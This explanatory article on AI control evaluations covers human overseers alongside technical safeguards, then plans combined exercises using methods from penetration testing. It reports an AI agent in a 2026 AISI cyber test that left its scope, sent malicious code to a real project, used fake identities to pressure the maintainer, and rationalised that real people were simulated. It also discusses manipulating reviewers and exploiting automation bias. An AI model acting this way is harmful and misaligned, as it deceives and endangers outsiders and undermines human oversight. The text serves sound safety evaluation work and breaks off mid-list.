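# Testing human overseers and technical safeguards together in AI control evaluations

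## What a control evaluation tests and where people come into it

AI systems now do work inside organisations that people used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and changing files. Their operators put safeguards around them. Some are technical safeguards, which are automated checks or restrictions such as a monitor that scans the system's output, a limit on what it can access, or a sandbox (a closed environment that keeps its actions away from the outside world). Others are people who approve the system's proposals, review its finished work, or decide how to respond to alarms.

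A control evaluation tests whether these safeguards would hold if the AI system worked against its operators. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines "control" and "evaluations" separately. Control is the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including halting it. Evaluations are systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or impacts. The report calls the field of AI control "nascent".

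The people who run a control evaluation assume that the system is hostile as a test condition, much as engineers test a bridge with more than its ordinary load. They don't have to believe that it is hostile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. A control evaluation relies less on that evidence because a red team (the people or models that play the attacker in an authorised test) produces the bad behaviour on purpose.

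The safeguards around an AI system have to work as a whole, including the people involved. An overseer is a person whose approval, review or escalation is one of those safeguards. Bengio and colleagues, in their survey of safeguards for the Safety Report, list the human in the loop alongside content filters and sandboxing. They note that people decide slowly and show automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output more than it deserves.

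### The jobs people do in oversight

"Human oversight" covers several jobs, and the people who do them look at different things.

| Job | What the overseer sees | What the overseer decides | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One proposed step, often with the AI system's own description and the results of automated checks | Go ahead, refuse, or ask for more | Whether the step happens at all |
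| Auditing a sample of work | Finished work, chosen at random or because a monitor scored it as suspicious | Whether the work is sound, and whether to open more of it | Whether anyone finds harm that has already gone through |
| Handling an alert | A warning, some log entries, and a queue of other warnings | Dismiss, investigate, escalate, or stop the system | Whether a correct detection leads to any response |
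| Granting access or exceptions | A request, a reason, and the rule that the request departs from | Whether to widen the system's permissions, how far and for how long | What every later action can reach |
| Reviewing from outside the organisation | Documents, test results, and whatever access the developer gives | Whether the developer's account of its safeguards stands up | Whether mistakes that insiders share come to light |

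The approver has the strongest position, since nothing happens until they act, but also the most tedious job. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Labelling data is very different from approving a change to a live system, but refusing a change usually takes extra effort too, because the approver has to explain a refusal but can approve with one click.

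AI systems can produce more output than a human auditor can read. An auditor who reads one item in fifty can judge each of those items correctly and still miss a bad one among the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research.

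An action waits if its approver does nothing, but in many set-ups the system carries on if an alert handler does nothing. One decision by the person who grants exceptions changes everyone else's job, because a standing exception can mean that the approver no longer sees a whole class of actions.

Outside review is the least developed of these jobs. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardised external audits. The Singapore Consensus also warns that developers use their most capable models internally before any outsider has oversight of them.

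In the same document, Bengio and colleagues describe developers handing parts of safety evaluation and oversight to AI systems, which makes it harder for a company to tell whether its own oversight works. In a control evaluation, an AI reviewer counts as a technical safeguard wherever it sits in the workflow, and the overseer is the person who handles the cases it escalates. If nobody handles them, there is no overseer at that point, and the evaluators should record that.

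### The auditor who is never wrong

Control evaluations usually simplify the human part. Some leave out the human auditor and stop scoring at the monitor. Others simulate a perfect auditor that has the correct answers, so any unsafe item that reaches the auditor counts as caught.

There are decent reasons for this, the most obvious being the amount of skilled labor required. A test with 1,000 items, at ten minutes of skilled reading each, takes about 167 hours, and the reading must be repeated after every change to the monitor. Software can repeat the technical half of the test overnight.

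Ethical problems are harder to solve with money. To learn whether someone gives in to deception or pressure, evaluators have to deceive or pressure them, or come close to it. Bengio and colleagues note in the Safety Report that ethical concerns make it difficult to evaluate manipulation in realistic settings.

Human reviewers also make an evaluation harder to repeat. A monitor with fixed settings can be run twice on the same items and give comparable scores. A reviewer in the second round remembers some of the items, knows that the organisation plants test cases, and may be tired or new to the team. Reviewers also differ from each other. Results from people are therefore noisier, and an evaluator comparing two versions of a monitor has good reason to avoid that noise.

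Assuming a perfect auditor is a reasonable way to isolate the technical safeguards. Every remaining failure is one that never reached a person, so the result is a best case. That result is misleading if treated as a forecast of how the system will perform in deployment.

Adding fallible human overseers can make a system less safe than its technical safeguards would be alone. Overseers stop some actions, but they also dismiss correct alerts, overrule failed checks and grant exceptions, which lets through actions that a machine would have blocked. A test that leaves out the auditor cannot detect this, so it is not a worst-case test.

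The Safety Report contains a few pieces of evidence on how far real reviewers are from perfect, though none was gathered from working overseers. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In another, 108 people spent 30 minutes on a realistic task with documents of 40,000 words and a $30 incentive, while an AI system tried to cause errors. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points, but the study had no human comparison, so it does not show whether a bad human adviser would have done as much damage. The report also cites a finding that people who know about AI, or use it often, are just as likely as anyone else to be deceived by AI-generated content.

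These results don't give an evaluator an error rate to use for a particular team. The participants were paid for a half-hour task, and staff whose job is to refuse things could make more errors or fewer. But the results do make an error rate of zero implausible. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues name oversight that stays reliable despite systematic human error as one of the open research frontiers.

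### Error, manipulation and social engineering

Overseers can approve the wrong thing even when no one is trying to make them do so. The people in the labelling experiment faced some extra effort but no adversary. Evaluators therefore need to know how often overseers err without an attack before they can attribute any errors to one.

Deliberate attempts to sway the overseer come on top of that. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, found that manipulation of a company's staff by its own AI systems had received little study. They also offer a way of sorting the attempts:

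- Persuasion changes a person's beliefs or values by argument or rhetoric, so that the person acts of their own accord. The argument may rest on reasons that are at least superficially valid, or it may work on social, emotional or cognitive biases.
- Deception leads the person to a false belief, either through a false statement or through the selective omission of contrary evidence.
- Inducement adds a benefit for doing the wrong thing.
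- Coercion adds a cost, such as a threat, for doing the right thing.

The Safety Report defines "manipulation" more narrowly, as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding. This excludes honest argument and also much coercion, since a person under threat may fully understand the situation. The wider grouping used by Dassanayake and colleagues is more useful for a control evaluation, because the outcome that matters is a wrong approval, however it was obtained.

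The fix still depends on why the overseer wrongly approved an item. Independent evidence about the item helps an overseer who was misled, but not one who knows the approval is wrong and fears the consequences of refusing. That overseer needs a second approver or a safe way to report the pressure.

Information security has an older term for part of this, *social engineering*. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions. The narrower ones cover tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, and the broader one adds unauthorised access and fraud. All of them require trickery, but an overseer can also give approval, and an attacker can get that through pressure without saying anything false. In AI oversight, social engineering therefore means getting a person to give access, information or approval by deceiving or pressuring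 them. This is no longer only a laboratory concern, because AI agents pressured a real reviewer in a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and training simulations

Security teams already run exercises of a related kind, under names that people tend to use loosely.

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to get past a system's security features under agreed constraints. According to one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. TechTarget's *social engineering penetration testing*, a trade-press explainer, describes a version that tests people rather than systems. Separating the two is convenient when an organisation is hiring testers, but it rules out finding combinations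 of a human weakness and a technical one.

A red-team exercise is broader. The Safety Report's glossary defines it as a systematic search by dedicated individuals or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The team can look beyond security features and may find a kind of failure that nobody had listed.

A training simulation is meant to benefit its participants. The closest entry in the same glossary is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants solve security problems to test and improve their skills. Missing something in training gives a participant a useful lesson. In an evaluation, the miss is a data point, which becomes invalid if a coach intervenes halfway through.

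A control evaluation takes its attacker from the red-team exercise, and its authorisation and limits from the penetration test. Unlike either, it is meant to measure a failure rate. One successful entry shows that a way in exists, which is often all a penetration tester's client needs to know. Someone deciding whether to rely on an overseer also needs to know how often the overseer fails, and under what conditions.

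### One code change and two safeguards

Suppose an AI coding agent proposes a change to an internal reporting tool. An automated check first confirms that the program still works and scans the change for a fixed list of forbidden patterns. A reviewer then reads the change, with the check's green mark at the top of the screen, and approves or refuses it.

The evaluators have put in a fault for the test. The change lets the whole company read a folder of dummy records that a written rule reserves for one team. A planted item like this is a harmless test case that looks unsafe in a known way and that an overseer should refuse.

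The evaluators first test the check by itself. As they expected, it misses the fault, because folder permissions are not on its list. They then test the reviewer by herself, in a quiet session, with no green mark and with instructions to look for problems, and she finds the fault. These separate results suggest that the pair is sound, since she catches what the check misses.

On a working afternoon, the reviewer may well not check the permissions, because she sees the green mark, assumes it covers them, and spends her attention on the part of the change that looks complicated. Both earlier results were correct, but the second came from testing her without the check, which she has in her actual job.

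The reviewer also sees a different mix of changes in deployment than in her test session. The check has already removed the obvious faults, so bad changes are rarer and probably harder to spot. The reviewer's presence can also affect the check. Engineers who know that a reviewer comes next may keep the list of forbidden patterns short to avoid false alarms, and the reviewer may have the authority to overrule a red mark.

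Operators who stack safeguards in this way rely on defence-in-depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain if one fails. The green mark puts that independence in doubt, and if the two safeguards are not independent, evaluators cannot calculate the pair's miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes attempts to quantify the joint success of several control strategies as a line of research, which suggests that no standard method exists yet.

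The evaluators can run a combined exercise, a planned test of overseers and technical safeguards both separately and together. Here, they would send comparable items with planted faults through the check alone, to reviewers alone, and through both in the order used in practice. If reviewers tend to catch these faults without the green mark but miss them with it, the first thing to fix is the mark, which should state what the check did and did not cover.

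## The July 2026 case in which AI agents pressed a real reviewer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally ran something close to a combined exercise. It was measuring how well AI agents could attack computer networks and had not planned to test a person's judgement. One agent sent malicious code to a real open-source software project, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused.

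### What AISI was testing

The test compared two cyber ranges, one of them new, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent tries to break into, here to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total.

AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it. To find out the most the models could do, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that stop a model from helping with attacks. The models aren't available to the public in that configuration.

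AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44.

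Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents. Some agents also found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't fully independent.

The attack combined a technical route with social engineering, but the defending side hardly combined technical safeguards with human oversight at all. AISI's sandbox protected its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. However, because the internet was open, the sandbox did not stop the agent from reaching the maintainer.

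### What limited the harm, and how AISI found out

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It gives much of the credit to the maintainer, who caught the malicious code, and to a member of the public, who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

On the morning of 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, AISI's general network security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring built to watch this evaluation as it ran. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* puts the length of the most serious sequence at 34.5 hours. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. An exercise that measured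 only the time from alert to response would have rated AISI well, because it would have left out the slow detection.

AISI called the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent from doing the same. The maintainer had become the last safeguard in someone else's experiment without agreeing to it, which raises a question of consent as well as security.

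Outside experts disagreed about how harshly to judge the design. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems, considered the experiment reasonable practice, but he too thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

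### Why the agent left its task

Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of an agent looking persistently for a way to finish a difficult task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned in Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident like this, and AISI's account includes several such decisions.

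In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. This can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. It hadn't been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

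It is harder to say whether the agent acted on the assumption that the maintainer was real. Willison quotes AISI's technical report as calling this uncertain. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agent first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, later wavered over whether it was in a simulation, and eventually wrote that the consequences were real while continuing the attack.

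### Replaying the incident with warnings added

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour. They shared findings but did their analyses independently, though some press accounts call this a joint review.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task can hold only a limited amount of text, so it periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, let the model continue, and recorded whether it went on with the attack. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

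They used up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. "Continuing" here includes preparing a further attack as well as carrying one out.

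The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from every sample before. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the number wasn't zero, and with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Still, the direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas sixteen pieces of information about the target had made no visible difference.

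A "warning" can therefore mean a fact about the target or a rule about what the agent may do, and the two had very different effects. The Indian Express reports in its summary of AISI's findings that the clarifications failed to slow the attacks, but it omits the prohibition. Two investigators could replay the same incident and disagree about whether warnings help if one gave the agent facts and the other gave it a rule. This is the most likely reason for any apparent conflict between AISI and Anthropic about warnings.

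Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often a fresh run would go wrong. In the original test, about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs included an unsanctioned action of any kind.

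The other models look worse in AISI's replays than in Anthropic's. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The results may also depend on the starting point, since each model in AISI's replays took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already prepared.

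### Treating real people as simulated

Mythos 5 often justified continuing by writing that the maintainer was part of the test. That guess isn't absurd in a cyber range, where the designers may well have invented some of the people, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model reached it by bad arguments. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

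Several of these reasons were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and the other routes looked blocked, so the designers must control the maintainer. It also inferred from the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers use such assistants. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake.

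Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They point out that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain it. Their suggestion that training rewarded this habit is more speculative, because they had little information about it. They also had to rely on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

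A mistaken view of the maintainer can't explain all of the attacks, either, because only 11 to 57% of the replays with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Why newer models did better

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. In each, it gave a model a cybersecurity task with a stated target and measured whether the model attacked someone outside the task. The models named GPT come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

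| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
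| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave differently in a setting with fewer obstacles, so equal rates don't show that the two models are equally safe. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs ended early, when the model ran out of room for text.

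Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better than it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues state AISI's position more cautiously than XenoSpectrum does. They conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, but they don't rule out that training helped.

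Anthropic knows what it changed in training, while AISI sees mainly the resulting behaviour, so the two may reasonably start from different assumptions. Both explanations could be partly right. To tell them apart, evaluators would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

The choice of scenario can also greatly affect the measured rate of harmful behavior. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a separate Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's simulated runs, compared with 0.3% in AISI's scenarios. The two tests also counted different things, so anyone who quotes a single rate for a model should say which test it came from.

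### Lessons for a planned exercise

According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and, by 1 October, had made enough changes to resume most evaluation work. It tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It has also been looking for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

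AISI (2026) now holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Containment comes first in a combined exercise too, but it is harder to achieve because the agent needs some way to reach an overseer. The evaluators can give it a channel that reaches only participants or simulated people, and block everything else. They should also clear the environment between runs, because anything one agent leaves behind becomes part of the next agent's test, and the runs are then no longer separate trials.

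Containing an agent makes a test less realistic. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in AISI's simulated scenarios that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it is hard to know how it would behave in a live system. This is a reason to interpret the results carefully, but it doesn't justify giving an agent access to strangers.

Someone also has to watch the exercise live, with the authority to stop it under conditions written down in advance. A review the next morning would have been too late to stop much of a 34.5-hour sequence. Whoever is watching should compare the agent's actions with the agreed scope rather than rely on the agent's explanation of them. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model may be harder to monitor if it describes harmful actions as harmless.

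Before the first run, evaluators should confirm that the agent can complete the task by the intended route with the same prompt and permissions it will have in the exercise. AISI has added such checks. Without them, evaluators can't tell whether an agent turned to the overseer by choice or because a configuration error had blocked the other routes.

The agent's instructions should state what is off limits. In an ordinary cyber test, evaluators can forbid all social engineering. In a combined exercise, pressure on certain overseers may be part of what is being tested, so the rule has to name the people the agent may approach and exclude everyone else. AISI's replays suggest that an explicit prohibition works far better than background information from which the agent must infer the limits. But there were still 3 attacks in 25 samples, so a prohibition can only supplement containment.

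Evaluators should expect the agent to treat real participants as simulated, particularly when the exercise includes both real and simulated people. Telling the agent that an overseer is real may not make it more careful, so the channel and the people watching have to limit the pressure on participants. Evaluators should still count a harmful action if the agent reasoned that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, because the same claim was false in the July incident.

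### Why one refusal gives no failure rate

The maintainer stopped that attack, but one refusal is weak evidence that human review works, because it is compatible with almost any failure rate. Even if reviewers in the same position approved malicious code 90% of the time, an incident like this would still end in a refusal one time in ten.

The larger numbers from the incident describe the models' behavior, not how often a reviewer had to make a decision. The 122 runs show how often models went out of scope, and the 19 actions show what they did. AISI's later scenarios have the same limitation because the people in them were simulated and the researchers measured what the models attempted.

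The maintainer's situation also differed from that of most overseers. Open-source maintainers receive code from strangers and owe them nothing. An overseer inside a company reviews output from a system their employer chose, perhaps with other items waiting and a manager who wants the work done. That overseer may also have a security team to ask. These differences could raise or lower the failure rate, and it isn't possible to tell which from this incident.

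Publicly known incidents may also overrepresent reviewers who noticed a problem, because a reviewer who unknowingly approves something harmful has nothing to report. To estimate a failure rate, evaluators need to know how many unsafe items reached reviewers, including those nobody caught.

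## Planning the exercise: what penetration testing of staff contributes

Evaluators who plan an exercise know how many unsafe items reached each reviewer, because they sent the items themselves. Security testers already know a good deal about trying to deceive an organisation's staff without causing damage. Evaluators of AI oversight can borrow much of that planning, but they have to change it where the attacker is an AI system that already works inside the organisation.

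Published methods range from small to very large. *Refining the POINTER "Human Firewall" Pentesting Framework* describes a three-stage method (prepare, test, remediate) for small firms. Its literature review kept 40 publications, few of which explained in detail how to test an organisation's people. *Towards a Social Engineering Test Framework* (Kelm and Volkamer, 2014) combines simulated attacks from outside with interviews and a review of internal documents.

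The largest exercises are threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack a financial firm's live systems as its most likely real attackers would. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets out the method in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes such tests compulsory for many large financial firms. The ECB updated its framework in February 2025 to match the EU rules (*TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025), but only the rules are legally binding, as the ECB (2025) notes in a guide for banks.

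These tests cover people, processes and technology together, and the ECB explains that they look for weaknesses in how the three interact. The green mark on the reviewer's screen in the code-change example is one such weakness.

### The decision and the harmless target

Planners should first settle which decision the exercise will inform. A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail, which suits a bank because it will stay open whatever the testers find. Evaluators of an AI system more often face a yes-or-no question, such as whether a coding agent's changes may go live after one person approves them. They should write down in advance which results would change the answer, because an exercise that can't change it isn't worth the reviewers' time.

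Success thresholds from staff testing can mislead in AI control evaluations, because an AI agent may need only one approval. Kelm and Volkamer suggest counting an attack as successful if at least 10 to 30% of the people approached fall for it, though they say this figure still needs confirmation. An agent could make 20 requests in an afternoon. If each has a 10% chance of approval and the requests are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

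Next, the planners choose something worth protecting and a harmless object to represent it. *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* (Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues, 2010) describes tests in which the tester tries to get hold of a marked asset, such as a laptop. In one version, the asset's owner knows about the test, helps set it up and monitors it. This version suits a test of everyone around the asset. In the other, the owner doesn't know, so the test includes the owner's behaviour.

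The same choice comes up with an AI agent. If the manager of the internal reporting tool knows about the planted fault, he can put it in and take it out safely. But if reviewers normally ask him whether a folder should be open to the whole company, he has to either give the test away or lie to them. In that case, it may be better to leave him uninformed and have someone else look after the fault.

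The target has to be harmless even if the attack works, as dummy records would be. *Sit Back, Relax, And Tell Me All Your Secrets* (Kirk, Foreman and colleagues, 2019) describes how three students tested an insurance company's staff at the company's request. The students obtained real accident reports and a credit card statement, which put customers' privacy at risk.

Tests with an AI agent also need to contain the effects of an approval. A tester who obtains a laptop can return it, but an approved code change may take effect within seconds, and the agent may build on it before anyone intervenes. The approve button should therefore look normal to the reviewer but send planted changes to a copy of the system.

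### Roles, channels and inside knowledge

In the tests by Dimkov and colleagues, the scope lists the places the tester may enter and the business processes the tester may exploit, such as the one for issuing a new password. The rules of engagement specify which means are allowed, including whether the tester may use social engineering. Buildings are mostly irrelevant for an AI agent, which reaches overseers through channels such as approval screens, chat, tickets, code comments and alert queues. The scope should list which overseers the agent may reach through each channel, since permission to comment on a code change doesn't include permission to message the reviewer privately.

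Small teams limit how much an exercise can test. Kelm and Volkamer recommend approaching different employees with different attacks, because each attempt can make people more suspicious. A team of four reviewers soon has no unsuspecting members left, so planners can either test fewer things properly or spread the exercise over a longer period.

Threat-led tests start from intelligence about real attackers, which specialists typically spend about four weeks gathering. There are far fewer known cases of AI agents pressuring staff, so evaluators have to start from what the system can access, whom it can contact, and what it has done in earlier tests.

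Planners also need to decide how much the simulated attacker knows. Security testers often treat inside knowledge as contaminating a test. The ECB points out that a firm's own employees have an advantage as testers because they know what its defences can detect, and it strongly encourages firms to use external testers. Kelm and Volkamer similarly want different people to run the outside and inside parts of a test if both happen at once.

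Withholding all inside knowledge from a simulated AI attacker would make the test too easy for the defenders. A deployed coding agent may have read months of comments from the same reviewer, and could learn from them which explanations she accepts. The simulated attacker should have whatever the deployed system could see, but not the exercise plan, the list of planted items or private information about participants. Planners should record what the attacker was given, because otherwise two runs of the same exercise may have quite different attackers.

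Even a well-informed attacker can get stuck before it reaches the part that the evaluators want to test. The European Commission allows the people managing a threat-led test to give testers a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them move on to the next stage. In a combined exercise, evaluators could show the reviewer an item that the monitor has blocked, to find out what she would have done with it. Even if she approved it, they couldn't count it as an attack that got past both safeguards.

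### Written authority

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) treats the rules of engagement as the document that lets testers carry out defined activities without asking for permission each time. This arrangement works only if the people who sign the document control everything the testers will interact with.

Penetration testers can face criminal charges even when their client has agreed to the test, if the client's authority to agree is disputed. In September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night to test its security. The state's court administration had hired them, and they carried a letter of authorisation. But the county owned the building, and the sheriff didn't accept that the state could authorise the entry. He arrested both men, who spent a night in jail and faced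 burglary charges. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and didn't drop them until January 2020.

*A Survey on Ethical Hacking* (2021) recommends making arrangements in advance so that physical testers don't get arrested. That means talking to anyone who might respond to a break-in as well as to the client. Similarly, the team that operates the agent in an AI exercise can't consent for everyone involved. It may also need to talk to the owner of the code repository, the company that hosts the messaging service, and the developer of the model, whose terms may restrict simulated attacks.

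Kelm and Volkamer also advise settling possible conflicts with the staff association before testing begins, because a test of employees can legally count as employee monitoring. Written approval from management doesn't settle the separate ethical question of whether staff should agree to being deceived.

The written agreement should also cover what happens to the results. In the insurance test, Kirk and colleagues worked under an agreement that named the permitted settings (physical, telephone and remote) and barred them from disclosing results outside the company for two years. Evaluators who intend to publish their findings or share them with a model's developer need to negotiate the disclosure terms before the test begins.

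A human tester can ask about an unclear clause in the agreement, but an AI agent may ignore even a clear one, as in some of the AISI replays. So if the agreement names six reviewers, the agent's account should be able to message only those six.

### The exercise directors and their stop rules

Exercise directors are the few people who know the whole plan, watch the exercise and can stop it. Their closest equivalent in a threat-led test is the control team, drawn mainly from the tested firm. The defending staff (the blue team) don't know a test is under way. The European Commission wants the control team to be as small as possible, because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. It also requires members to be senior enough to have access to the management board.

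Under TIBER-EU, a test manager from the public authority can refuse to recognise a test if someone has compromised its quality, safety or secrecy, so the control team doesn't have the final say on whether the test counts. AI evaluators could give this power to a person who doesn't report to the team that wants to deploy the system. That person should be able to declare the exercise invalid even if the results look good.

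One director should also understand the everyday workflow. Kelm and Volkamer recommend informing at least one employee before each attack, preferably someone in the IT department, who can tell the testers if an internal process has gone wrong. If approvals are slow because the ticketing system is down, the directors need to know before they attribute the delay to the reviewers' caution.

The directors also have to plan for the defenders doing their job well. The European Commission lists the blue team's own actions among the risks, since people who believe they are under attack may interrupt critical services. An overseer who spots a planted item might suspend the agent across the company or report a security incident to a customer. The directors should let the response run long enough to see whether it works, then contain it before it affects outsiders.

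A stop rule is a condition, written in advance, that ends the exercise or one part of it. In the test by Kirk and colleagues, the caller ended the call after the employee had rejected two false credentials, to avoid putting staff on alert. That rule mostly protected the test, and the people being tested need rules that protect them as well. The European Commission also prohibits testers from certain acts, such as destroying equipment without authorisation, deliberately disrupting critical functions and including out-of-scope systems without authorisation.

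The following rules would suit an exercise with a coding agent.

| What the directors see | What they stop |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to contact someone who is not on the list | The agent and the whole exercise |
| A planted change leaves the test copy | The whole exercise, until they have reversed the change |
| They lose their live view of the agent's actions | The agent, until the view is back |
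| A real security incident begins | The whole exercise, so that staff can deal with it |
| A participant is distressed or asks to stop | All contact with that participant |
| The agent reaches the agreed number of attempts on one item | Further messages about that item |
| The agreed end date passes | The agent's access, automatically |

The last rule has an equivalent in security testing, where the European Commission lists "scope and date kill switches" among the procedures testers must carry out. A human caller can hang up when a rule applies, but an AI agent needs a switch outside its control, which the directors should test before the first run. If the agent runs through nights and weekends, they also need enough people to cover those hours.

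If the directors stop the agent after its third message, nobody knows what the reviewer would have done after the fourth, so the run isn't a success for the reviewer. Recording it as a refusal would make the reviewers look better than they are, particularly if the stop rule tends to end the runs where the agent is most persistent.

### Rating the difficulty of a test message

Suppose 20% of staff fall for a test email in spring and 5% fall for another in autumn. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether staff became more careful or the autumn email was less convincing. The same problem affects trials of phishing training if the messages sent before and after the course differ in difficulty.

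NIST's Phish Scale addresses this problem for emails. Steves, Greene and Theofanos introduced it in *Categorizing human phishing difficulty* (2020). Raters score two things:

- **Cues** are the visible signs that something is wrong, such as spelling errors, a sender's address that doesn't match the name, or a demand to act at once. The raters count them. A message with fewer cues is harder to detect.
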